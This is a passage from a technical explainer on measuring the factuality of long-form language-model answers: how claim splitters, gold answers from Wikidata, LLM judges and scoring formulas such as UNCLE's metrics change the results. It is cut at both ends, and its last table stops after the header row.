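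Because every claim has equal weight, the score depends on how many claims the splitter produces. Not counting the claim that *V for Vendetta* is a film, the invented answer contains six claims: the running time, the language, Paterson, Silver, the Wachowskis and Cameron. Four of the six are true, so the score is 67%. If the splitter makes separate claims for Lana and Lilly Wachowski, five of seven are true, and the score is 71%. Other ways of splitting the answer are just as defensible.

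| Way of splitting | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences, except the one about awards | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| One claim for all the producers | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| One claim for Silver, one for the Wachowskis | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| One claim for each producer | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| One claim for each producer, and one that it is a film | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The text and its errors are the same in every row. The sentence about awards appears in no row because it makes no factual statement about the film, but grading by aspect counts it as an expression of uncertainty.

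### How much the splitter matters

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested this effect on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. They varied only the splitter. Four splitters prompted a language model, one used a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and one combined the two approaches.

One paper's opening example is a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. Babbage was English and not a food critic. A method that splits the sentence finely produces four claims, two of them true, for a score of 50%. A coarser method might produce only two claims, that he was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic. Both are false, so the score drops to 0%.

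The researchers counted how many claims each splitter produced that the original sentence supported. The average ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography, and FActScore's own prompt produced around 32. The highest number came from a prompt whose examples broke every sentence into single properties and relations between two things, following Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts. Different splitters also gave the same biographies different FActScores. The researchers point out that the score therefore reflects the splitter's faults as well as those of the model that wrote the text.

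More claims are not always better. A splitter can raise the count by repeating one piece of information across many small claims, and the measure would not penalize this. Very short claims can also lose the context needed to check them, the problem most later methods try to solve.

### Keeping only what can be checked

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that FActScore's method suits biographies but not most other texts. An explanation may include advice, comparisons or opinions, and a splitter that extracts everything turns these into claims that no source can confirm. Their examples of bad claims come from SAFE, an earlier method that splits an answer, rewrites the claims and checks them with Google Search. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" and turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place.

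VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it. For example, it would keep Jensen Huang's founding of NVIDIA in California in 1993 as one claim. The extractor processes one sentence at a time, but it also receives up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace "he" or "it" with a name.

Three annotators, who had no correct list to refer to, compared the claims from VeriScore and SAFE to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. The number of claims also varied with the kind of text, as one would hope. GPT-4's responses produced about two claims per sentence for biographies and 0.03 for short stories.

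Fewer, fuller claims are still hard to check. When annotators compared 320 of them with search results, they found 55% supported and about 3% contradicted. The search results were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts these inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score may mean that the search failed. A gold answer avoids this problem because it always provides a value for comparison.

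### Checking a claim together with its context

Replacing pronouns solves only part of the problem. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) describe a claim that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor. A checker accepted it, presumably because Perry did star in a sitcom. The text was about a different show, and the checker rejected the claim once it named that show.

But when a claim is rewritten to add context, the checker may judge the added words too. One biography stated that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his career. The rewritten claim added an alternative name for him that belonged to a different wrestler. The checker rejected the whole claim, although the part that needed checking was correct.

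DnDScore therefore gives the checker the short claim to judge and the longer version to identify what the short claim refers to. The researchers applied several combinations of splitting and rewriting to the biographies from FActScore's 12 models, using the finest splitter from the earlier study and a newer one that splits and rewrites in one step.

| Claims | Average number per biography | Average score |
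|---|---|---|
| Earlier splitter, short claims | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Earlier splitter, rewritten claims | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Newer splitter, short claims | 36.0 | 35.9% |
| Newer splitter, rewritten claims | 36.0 | 47.7% |
| Newer splitter, short claims with rewritten ones as context | 36.0 | 51.6% |

Changing only the splitter moved the average score by about three points, from 33.0% to 35.9%. This is less than the invented example might suggest, probably because many differences cancel out over thousands of long biographies. Removing repeated claims cut the earlier splitter's output from 43.5 claims to 24.0 but lowered the score by less than a point. Adding context had a much larger effect, raising the score by 12 to 16 points. The highest score, 61.5%, came from rewriting the sentences before splitting them and then showing the checker the rewritten sentence as well.

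Nearly all the changed verdicts went from false to true. With the newer splitter, adding context reversed 17% of the verdicts on short claims, and only about one in 35 of these reversals went from true to false. Many of the original rejections were probably mistakes, since it is hard to check a claim about an unnamed "she". But these biographies have no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the score can change, but not which value is right. A model that scores 33% on one version of the procedure may be as accurate as one that scores 50% on another.

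### Restoring conditions and relations

A claim can distort the text even if it names everyone involved. Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from answers to real users' questions. They found 12.7% of the facts incomplete. Of these, 38% left unclear who or what they were about, which is the problem that replacing pronouns and names is meant to fix. Another 51% had lost a condition, as in the earlier gold price example, and 6% made a comparison with one side missing.

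The splitter also left out relations between facts, an average of 1.24 per response, compared with about 24.5 extracted facts. A statement that one fact caused another can be false even when both facts are correct, and a checker that tests each fact separately cannot detect the error.

VeriFact adds a repair step between splitting and checking. Three language models look for incomplete facts by examining each extracted fact for the faults that the annotators had identified. A program looks for missing relations by finding words in the answer that appear in none of the facts, and the models decide whether these words express a cause, a condition or an order in time. Another prompt then rewrites the faulty facts or adds new ones.

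A single model agreed poorly with the annotators about which facts were faulty (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). VeriFact therefore repairs every fact that at least one of three models flags. This caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing relations that the annotators found. It also flags many sound facts, which the researchers accept because rewriting a sound fact should leave it correct. The repairs reduced missing relations by 37%, and the method produced 19.2% fewer incomplete facts than the best alternative, though a substantial share of its facts were still incomplete.

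How much such repairs help depends on the kind of question. They would help little with UNCLE's aspects, such as a film's running time or language, which rarely come with conditions. A disease's possible treatments would benefit more, since a treatment may suit only some patients.

### Separating a fact from its qualifiers

VeriScore keeps conditions and dates inside a claim, so it rejects all of a claim that gives the population of France correctly but for the wrong year. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes keeping this context but counting it separately. It represents a simple fact as a triple and attaches details such as time and place as qualifiers, much as Wikidata does.

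For example, TriQua stores the statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments, as one triple for the population with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The checker receives all three parts together and marks any that are wrong. Each part counts as one unit, so the statement would get two thirds of the credit if only the year were wrong.

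The researchers tested the score on 157 of ChatGPT's biographies with FActScore's human labels. They compared TriQua with VeriScore and with RefChecker, a method that uses triples without qualifiers. When Qwen3.5-397B did both the splitting and the checking, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 8.2 points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua had the smallest average error with all five models they tried. Without partial credit for the parts of a fact, its error rose to 9.2 points, so this partial credit accounts for its lead over VeriScore.

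These differences are small, and a method that counts in small units may come closer to the human scores simply because those scores are shares of atomic facts as FActScore splits them. RefChecker also ranked the biographies slightly better than TriQua did with three of the five models.

The splitters in the study also differed in how many facts they extracted. From the same 200 answers to LongFact prompts, RefChecker extracted 5,198 facts, VeriScore 10,686 and TriQua 10,032, or 15,216 if the qualifiers count separately and repeated units are included. On the biographies the three methods were much closer, with 3,253 to 3,567 facts before TriQua's qualifiers were counted. Biographies consist largely of simple facts, and the methods diverge on more complicated texts.

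Splitting a claim into parts does not always help the checker. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger supplied short claims together with the evidence, Qwen3.5-397B scored 86.2 out of 100 on whole claims and 85.9 on TriQua's parts.

### Keeping the sentence whole

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks most sentences without splitting them. It first drops sentences with nothing to verify. A language model then lists the pairs of entities that each remaining sentence connects, such as a discoverer and a discovery. These pairs form a graph, with entities as points and connections as lines.

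If all the entities in the graph are connected and no two are more than three steps apart, the checker checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each pair of entities, with the full sentence as context. The sentence counts as refuted if any pair is refuted, and as supported if every pair is supported. If the evidence doesn't settle some pairs, the program writes a new claim about them and searches again.

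The researchers tested this on 5,020 sentences from 380 long answers, labeling the sentences by tracing human-checked claims back to them. For a fair comparison, they also tested the methods on the 2,468 sentences for which ElementCheck, VeriScore and FastFact, a cheaper claim-based method, had all produced a verdict. They used GPT-4o-mini as the model and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each label.

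| Method | Two labels (supported or not) | Three labels (supported, refuted, not enough evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| FastFact | 65.1% | 48.0% |

ElementCheck and VeriScore are almost equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest, but ElementCheck is better at distinguishing false sentences from those that lack evidence. It also has fewer units to check per answer, about 18 sentences compared with 34 claims for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. The graph itself contributes little to the accuracy. When the researchers chose the same share of sentences for closer checking at random or by length, two-label accuracy was less than one point lower.

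ElementCheck labels whole sentences, but a sentence can contain both true and false claims, which is why FActScore splits sentences up. In the invented answer, the sentence containing "a 133-minute English-language film" has a wrong running time and a correct language, and ElementCheck would have to label all of it refuted. The method is therefore better suited to finding sentences that need correction than to measuring how much of an answer is true.

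### What a fixed list settles

None of these methods determines whether the Wachowskis are one claim or two, but with preset aspects this doesn't affect the number of items to grade. The question about *V for Vendetta* has six aspects, and "producer" counts as one whether a splitter would make one claim or three from that sentence. Adding that *V for Vendetta* is a film doesn't change the number either. Some formulas leave aspects out of the denominator when the answer expresses doubt about them, but neither the wording nor the splitter can add a seventh aspect.

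An evaluator can split the text into claims first and still keep this advantage if it then matches each claim to an item on the list, as LongRecall does. The claims about Silver and the Wachowskis would both match "producer", and no claim would match "distribution format". A bad split could still cause a wrong verdict on an aspect, but it could not change the number of aspects.

Dividing a question into aspects also involves arbitrary choices. If Yang and colleagues had made each of the four producers a separate aspect, the question would have nine aspects instead of six, and the producers would account for four ninths of them instead of one sixth. But the evaluators make this choice once, before any model answers, and apply it to every model. In claim-based grading, a splitter decides how to divide each answer into claims, and the answer's style can influence that decision.

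The drawback is that the evaluators don't check anything that isn't on the list. They miss the false claim about the director and any false connection between two correct values, such as a claim that the film won its award for its production design. They also have to give a single verdict on the producers, although the answer names three and omits one.

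## How is each statement checked against its gold answer?

In UNCLE, Yang and colleagues have GPT-4o choose among three verdicts for each aspect of a long answer:

- **Uncertain:** the statement expresses doubt or admits a lack of knowledge.
- **Correct:** the statement is definite and doesn't contradict the gold answer. It may give only part of the gold answer, provided it adds nothing false.
- **Incorrect:** the statement is definite and contradicts the gold answer, or the paragraph never mentions the aspect.

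For the invented paragraph about *V for Vendetta*, these rules give the following verdicts.

| Aspect | Gold answer | Invented answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 132 minutes | 133 minutes | Incorrect |
| Original language | English | English | Correct |
| Production designer | Owen Paterson | Owen Paterson | Correct |
| Producer | Joel Silver, Grant Hill, Lilly Wachowski, Lana Wachowski | Joel Silver and the Wachowskis | Correct |
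| Distribution format | video on demand | (not mentioned) | Incorrect |
| Award received | Saturn Award for Best Actress | "I am not sure" | Uncertain |

Three of these verdicts are open to dispute. The first is on the running time, where 133 minutes gets the same verdict as 90 would, even though a difference of one minute may come from rounding. Evaluators could allow a margin of error, but they would need a different one for each kind of number. One percent is just over a minute for this film's running time but about twenty years for a year of birth.

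The producers aspect counts as correct even though the answer omits Grant Hill, and it would still be correct if the answer named only Joel Silver. Adding one wrong name would make it incorrect. A model that can reliably name only one producer therefore does best to name only him. This rule suits an evaluator who mainly wants to count false statements, but an aspect marked "correct" may be incomplete.

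The missing distribution format is marked "incorrect", just as a false one would be, although only a false one would mislead a reader. The rules for short-form questions don't mention omissions, and they count a reply that declines to answer as "uncertain". So a model that doesn't know the format can get "incorrect" for leaving it out of a paragraph but "uncertain" for declining to answer when asked directly. Some of the difference between a model's long-form and short-form results may come from marking omissions as incorrect.

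### How reliably the judge applies the rules

Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 100 randomly selected samples of GPT-4o's grading. They report 95% agreement and 5% errors for long answers, and 93% agreement and 3% errors for short answers. They don't explain the remaining 4% for short answers. If each sample was a single verdict, five errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate between about 2% and 11%.

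In both types of error the paper describes, GPT-4o accepts answers it should reject. When a gold answer has several values, GPT-4o may accept an answer that combines some of them with a false one. For instance, if the invented paragraph had listed James Cameron among the producers, GPT-4o might have missed the error. It may also accept a long number that is only close to the right one, which probably matters more for the mass of a planet than for the length of a film.

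SLAQ, the benchmark in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of 250 short answers and 94.8% of 250 facts in long answers. The researchers had developed the grading rules on separate topics, so they did not tune the rules to the answers in this test.

These checks show that current judges are fairly reliable at comparing an answer with a stored value. UNCLE's check can't show whether the stored value is right, because the annotators checked the same comparison.

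### The same value in different words

Exact match, the simplest way to compare two answers, accepts an answer only if its wording is the same as the reference, apart from details such as capitalization. This fails for many of UNCLE's dates. The gold answer for William Waldegrave's date of birth is "1946-08-15T00:00:00Z", a format no biography would use. The grading prompt includes this case as an example so that the judge accepts "August 15, 1946".

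Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how many correct answers exact match rejects. In a pilot study, two language models answered questions from three public collections, and annotators judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser test, which requires only that the answer contain the reference, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. That test would also accept "Owen Paterson did not design the production", since it contains the right name.

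An LLM judge can compare meanings instead, but it needs rules for what counts as the same answer. FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues built later, accepts aliases, abbreviations, spelling variants and different units, so "2 hours 12 minutes" would match "132 minutes". It also accepts an answer that is more specific than the reference and consistent with it, such as a full date where the reference gives only the year. If a question requires several items and the answer gives only some of them, FactForm marks the answer as partial and usually gives it an intermediate score, whereas UNCLE marks it as correct.

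### Correct but less precise answers

If the gold answer for a birthplace is Westcliff-on-Sea, a town in Essex, UNCLE's rules count a paragraph that gives the birthplace as England as correct, because it doesn't contradict the gold answer. Taken literally, the rules would also accept any larger area that contains the town.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose storing several gold answers for each question, ordered from the most to the least precise. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A model's answer gets two scores:

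- accuracy = 1 if the answer matches any gold answer, and 0 otherwise
- informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the most precise gold answer it matches, or 0 if it matches none

The constant λ sets how quickly informativeness falls as answers become vaguer. If λ is about 0.69, informativeness halves at each step, from 1 for the town to 0.5 for the county and 0.25 for the country. All three answers have an accuracy of 1.

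To build a dataset of this kind, Yona and colleagues took 12,452 questions from an existing collection and looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the entities. The language model PaLM 2 then used these descriptions to write the less precise answers. The descriptions are useful because they cover what matters about an entity, while a property chosen at random might be irrelevant. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the gold answers were factually correct, but some were trivial, such as "a music label" as the answer to which music label represents a singer.

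When the models answered as usual, accepting less precise answers raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. The models tended to give specific details even when they didn't know them. Asked when Mark Bils was born, for instance, ChatGPT gave a different full date in 1958 each time, and only the year was right. The gain rose to nearly 20 points when the researchers sampled several answers from the model and kept only what the answers had in common, which here would be "1958". Scoring against a single precise gold answer therefore undervalues a model that gives only as much detail as it knows. The experiments used PaLM 2, so the gains may differ for current models.

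Text similarity is an unreliable check because it can score a correct but less precise answer almost as low as a wrong one. On BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, answers that matched the precise gold answer averaged 0.83, correct but less precise answers averaged 0.28, and wrong answers averaged 0.26.

Vague answers are also easier to guess. As Yona and colleagues point out, a Russian-sounding name suggests that someone was born in Russia, but not in which city. UNCLE gives such a guess full credit. SLAQ's rules accept a more general answer only if it still answers the question, but an example in its prompt is generous. For a question about how to obtain a fractal-like shape, the gold answer is "finite subdivision rule", but the prompt also accepts that fractals come from repeating a pattern at different scales, which describes fractals in general without naming the rule.

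### When the gold answer is incomplete or outdated

Even a judge that compares perfectly will give wrong verdicts if the gold answer is incomplete. A true fact may be missing from a knowledge base because no editor has added it.

How much this matters depends on the property. A person has only one date of birth, so a different date contradicts the gold answer, but a film can win many awards. If a paragraph about *V for Vendetta* names an award that isn't in Wikidata, the judge can treat Wikidata's list as complete and mark the aspect incorrect, which penalizes true statements that Wikidata lacks. Or it can treat the list as incomplete and mark the aspect correct, but then it would also mark an invented Oscar correct. UNCLE's wording fits the second choice better, because naming another award doesn't contradict the gold answer, but the rules don't address this case explicitly.

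Another option is to give no verdict. Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with LLM judges that saw only the reference answers. These judges were prompted not to treat a missing fact as false, and to return no score if the references did not settle the question. But for four of the researchers' earlier graders, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so leaving such answers out of a score would mostly remove correct ones.

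Gold answers can also be outdated or too narrow. One question in the study asks for the largest city in Ohio, and its gold answer is Cleveland, although Columbus is now larger. Another asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. Its only gold answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the response being judged was "Melbourne". A judge that chose between correct and incorrect using only the gold answers scored the responses to both questions 0.

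To estimate how common such cases are, Feng and colleagues sampled 998 answers by five question-answering systems from EVOUNA, a collection already labeled against reference answers. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers, and a third person resolved their disagreements. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were factually wrong.

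The references therefore caused far more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. The 30% is a share of only the rejected answers, which made up about half the sample by design. EVOUNA's references come from trivia and search questions, so the share could be higher or lower for UNCLE's gold answers, which come from Wikidata.

### Looking up the facts before rejecting an answer

FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference but looks for other evidence before rejecting one that doesn't. It has three steps:

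1. A language model sees only the question and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia. A second call to the model turns the retrieved passages into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question.
2. A judge receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. The form asks whether the answer commits to one claim, how this claim relates to the references, whether the note supports it, and whether it contains a false statement about the thing asked.
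3. A program converts the choices on the form into a score.

| Finding on the form | Score |
|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Gives only some of the requested items, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
| Differs from the references, the note doesn't settle it, and the judge believes it is correct / is unsure / believes it is wrong | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |
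| Offers several candidates without choosing one | 0.25 |
| Gives no real answer | 0 |

A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The result makes up 90% of the final score, and the other 10% is the judge's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. For example, an answer that names three of four producers would get 0.6 from the form if the note did not settle the matter. If the judge's estimate were 0.5, the final score would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59.

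When a model expresses doubt but still gives an answer, such as "Owen Paterson", FactForm grades the answer, while UNCLE records uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues compared the graders on the 384 answers that the annotators ultimately judged correct or incorrect. They gave more weight to answers from groups they had sampled less heavily. In the table, the lenient error is the average score a grader gave to wrong answers, and the strict error is the average amount by which its scores for correct answers fell short of 1. The balanced error is the mean of the two.

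| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Reference appears in the answer | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Exact match does very badly here, partly because many of the answers are full sentences, as statements in a long answer would be. FactForm's advantage comes from rejecting fewer correct answers, but it is more lenient towards wrong answers than the judge that chose between correct and incorrect.

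The retrieved facts account for part of the improvement. Giving the notes to the three LLM judges that had used only references reduced their balanced errors from 0.112–0.116 to 0.095–0.097. The effect was largest where the references were faulty. In an earlier set, EVOUNA marked 26 factually correct answers as incorrect. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. The form also helps, since FactForm had a balanced error of 0.087 even without notes.

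Retrieval also introduced some errors. One question asks which number on the Beaufort wind scale corresponds to a gale, and the reference answer is 8. A loosely worded note described gales as covering forces 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted the wrong answer "9".

The extra step helped little where the references were sound. On answers that EVOUNA marked correct, the simple correct-or-incorrect judge had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm's advantage also depended on the judge model. All the results above used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 on the answers that every LLM grader scored, against 0.050 to 0.051 for the judges that used only references, although these differences were within the margin of error.

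Feng and colleagues tested their method only on short answers, but it suits preset aspects well because the note depends only on the question. Evaluators could write one note for each aspect and use it to grade every model. A note would probably help more with an aspect such as the awards for *V for Vendetta* than with the film's original language, for which Wikidata's value is already complete.

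### When the judge disagrees with the gold answer

An LLM judge's own knowledge of the facts it grades can affect its verdicts, even when the prompt tells it to use the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible, such as one famous goalkeeper in place of another. Each question had one answer to grade that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A judge that follows the reference should accept whichever answer matches the reference in its prompt.

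The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the thirteen judges after the replacement. SciQ consists of science questions, and FreshQA includes questions about facts that change over time.

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
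| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements on SciQ. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the replaced reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, although Lee and colleagues describe the drops as substantial for all the judges.

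Several results suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused these errors. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question. It was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to be less certain. With random replacements on SciQ, stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning helped slightly.

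GPT-4o is also UNCLE's judge, but the conflict arises only when the judge's knowledge differs from the gold answer, so these figures don't mean that half of UNCLE's verdicts are wrong. Wikidata's errors resemble the plausible replacements more than the random ones, as with the medical college whose founding year was off by two. When Wikidata is wrong, a judge that ignores the gold answer may even reach the right verdict.

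But the judge's knowledge can be outdated too. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that a judge without the latest information may prefer an outdated answer. When a company moves its headquarters, either the knowledge base or the judge may still have the old location. If the judge silently corrects some gold answers, evaluators can't tell which answers it used, and two judges may in effect grade against different gold answers.

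SLAQ's grading prompt allows such corrections under a rule called "World Knowledge Override". The judge may accept an answer that conflicts with the gold answer if the answer is true, widely accepted and common knowledge, and directly answers the question. The prompt instructs the judge to use this rule sparingly. In its example, the question is who is considered the primary inventor of the telephone, and the gold answer is Alexander Graham Bell. The judge may accept "Antonio Meucci conceived the telephone first" if its knowledge strongly supports Meucci.

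The example fits the rule poorly because the dispute over who invented the telephone is well known, and someone could have conceived of it first without being considered its primary inventor. The rule also helps least with obscure topics, which make up half of SLAQ. It can correct a gold answer that most people would recognize as wrong, but such errors are probably rare in Wikipedia, where SLAQ's gold answers come from.

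In FactForm, the judge uses its own knowledge more cautiously, only when an answer differs from the references and the note does not settle the matter. If the judge then believes the answer is correct, the answer scores 0.75 instead of 1. FactForm also records which verdicts depended on the judge's own knowledge.

### How wrong verdicts affect measures of uncertainty

Researchers often use verdicts to test whether a model is more confident when it is right. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, calculate how wrong labels change this measure when half the answers are correct. If the true AUROC is A and e of N labels are wrong,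 then:

- expected change from random errors ≈ (e ÷ N) × |2A − 1|
- largest possible change ≤ 2e ÷ N

Random label errors move the measured AUROC towards 0.5. With a true AUROC of 0.85 and 10% of the labels wrong, the expected drop is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, to about 0.78. If the errors fell on the answers where they lower the AUROC most, it could drop to about 0.65.

Feng and colleagues show why errors that all go in one direction are particularly misleading. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. If one method assigns a correct answer a confidence of 1.00 and another assigns it 0.72, the squared errors are 0 and about 0.08, and the first method looks better. If exact match wrongly rejects the answer, the errors become 1 and about 0.52, and the second method looks better, as the less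 confident method always does after a wrong rejection.

This changed their pilot's result. The researchers used exact-match labels to choose among several methods of assigning confidence, including the models' own stated confidence. On new answers, the chosen methods had a Brier score, where lower is better, that was 0.239 lower than the stated confidence under exact match but 0.103 higher under human labels. A system that showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 with the chosen methods than with the stated confidence, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the difference in Brier score under human labels was only 0.017, which could be due to chance.

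In UNCLE, incomplete gold answers could favor cautious models in a similar way. If the judge treats the list of awards as complete, it marks a model "incorrect" for confidently naming a real award missing from Wikidata, but "uncertain" for expressing doubt. The same gold answer also determines whether the award counts as a known aspect, so a model may appear not to know something it does know if Wikidata lacks it.

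### Tasks with a computable answer

Amit and colleagues avoid uncertain gold answers by using tasks whose answers a program can compute. Tasks in their benchmark, SALT, require long outputs such as the product of two matrices, the output of a Python function or the complement of a DNA sequence. Other tasks are to find every true or false value that follows from a set of logical formulas, and to list all the animals in a passage in order. A program generates the problems, so it can produce new ones that aren't in any model's training data. SALT grades each number, letter or word separately by exact match, so no judge has to decide how close an answer is. If the correct matrix entry is 135, −135 is wrong.

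SALT compares the output with the correct answer position by position, so if a model leaves out the third letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter is out of place and matches only by chance. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, scores rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict method because the tasks require each item to be in the right place.

SALT's labels are much more dependable than those from a knowledge base, but the benchmark doesn't test what a model knows about the world. A program can't compute facts such as who the production designer of *V for Vendetta* was. Models that do well on SALT also tend to do well on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But when Amit and colleagues ranked measures of model confidence, the rankings on SALT and MMLU-Pro agreed only weakly. A confidence measure that works well for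 matrix entries may therefore work poorly for facts about films.

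## How do the verdicts become a score?

The simplest score is the share of aspects that the grader marks correct. For the invented paragraph about *V for Vendetta*, that is three of six, or 50%. But the admission of doubt about the awards then counts the same as the wrong running time. Scoring formulas differ mainly in how they treat doubt, omissions and false statements, so the same verdicts can produce very different scores.

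### Finding out what the model knows

Yang and colleagues want to reward doubt only where a model lacks knowledge, so they first test each model's knowledge. They ask each aspect's short-form question five times at temperature 1, where the model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities. The aspect counts as known for that model if at least one of the five replies is correct, and as unknown otherwise. They then ask for the paragraph at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word, and tell it to express uncertainty about any aspect it is unsure of.

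Suppose the knowledge of the model that produced the invented answer covers the duration, language, designer and producers but not the distribution format or the award. The following table combines this information with the verdicts.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | language, designer, producer | duration | |
| Unknown | | distribution format | award |

UNCLE's five metrics are ratios of the counts in such a table. The last column shows the result if the grader accepts 133 minutes as close enough to 132.

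| Metric | Formula | 133 minutes incorrect | 133 minutes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | correct ÷ (correct + incorrect) | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Uncertain accuracy | unknown and uncertain ÷ all uncertain | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Known-to-correct rate | known and correct ÷ all known | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Unknown-to-uncertain rate | unknown and uncertain ÷ all unknown | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expression accuracy | (known and correct + unknown and uncertain) ÷ all aspects | 4/6 | 5/6 |

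Factual accuracy excludes the aspects the model expresses doubt about, so a model can raise it by expressing doubt whenever it is unsure. If the model also expresses doubt about things it knows, its known-to-correct rate falls. A model that expresses doubt about everything has an unknown-to-uncertain rate of 100% and a known-to-correct rate of 0%.

Uncertain accuracy is unreliable when a model seldom expresses doubt. The invented answer gets 100% based on a single sentence. Llama 3 70B has an uncertain accuracy of 40% on long answers, but its published rates imply that it expressed doubt about fewer than one aspect in 200, or roughly 90 of the 20,000 in the benchmark.

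Expression accuracy combines the two rates that depend on knowledge. If k is the share of aspects the model knows, then:

- expression accuracy = k × known-to-correct rate + (1 − k) × unknown-to-uncertain rate

The score therefore rises with k even if the model becomes no better at expressing doubt. On long answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.0% and Qwen2 7B scored 41.4%, although Qwen2 7B expressed doubt on 4.0% of the aspects it didn't know and Claude on only 1.0%. The formula implies that Claude knew about 75% of the aspects and Qwen2 about 49%. If Qwen2 had known the same share of aspects as Claude but kept its own two rates, it would have scored about 61%, so most of the gap reflects the difference in how much the models know.

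The known aspects also differ from model to model, so two models can write about the same six aspects and have their known-to-correct rates computed on different ones. A weak model's rate covers only the facts it produced in the probe, which are probably easier on average than those a strong model knows.

### Correct answers that earn nothing

Expression accuracy gives credit for expressing doubt about an unknown aspect, but not for answering correctly. If the invented paragraph had said that the film was available as video on demand, its factual accuracy would rise from 3/5 to 4/5, but its expression accuracy would stay at 4/6. If it had instead expressed doubt about the format, its factual accuracy would be 3/4 and its expression accuracy 5/6.

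This makes sense if the correct answer was a lucky guess. A model that misses a question five times and then states the answer as fact is taking a risk that the reader can't see, and rewarding it would encourage guessing. But the argument depends on the probe, which uses only five samples. The table shows how often a model would give at least one correct reply in five, given its chance of answering correctly each time.

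| Chance that one reply is correct | Labeled known after 5 replies | Labeled known after 50 replies |
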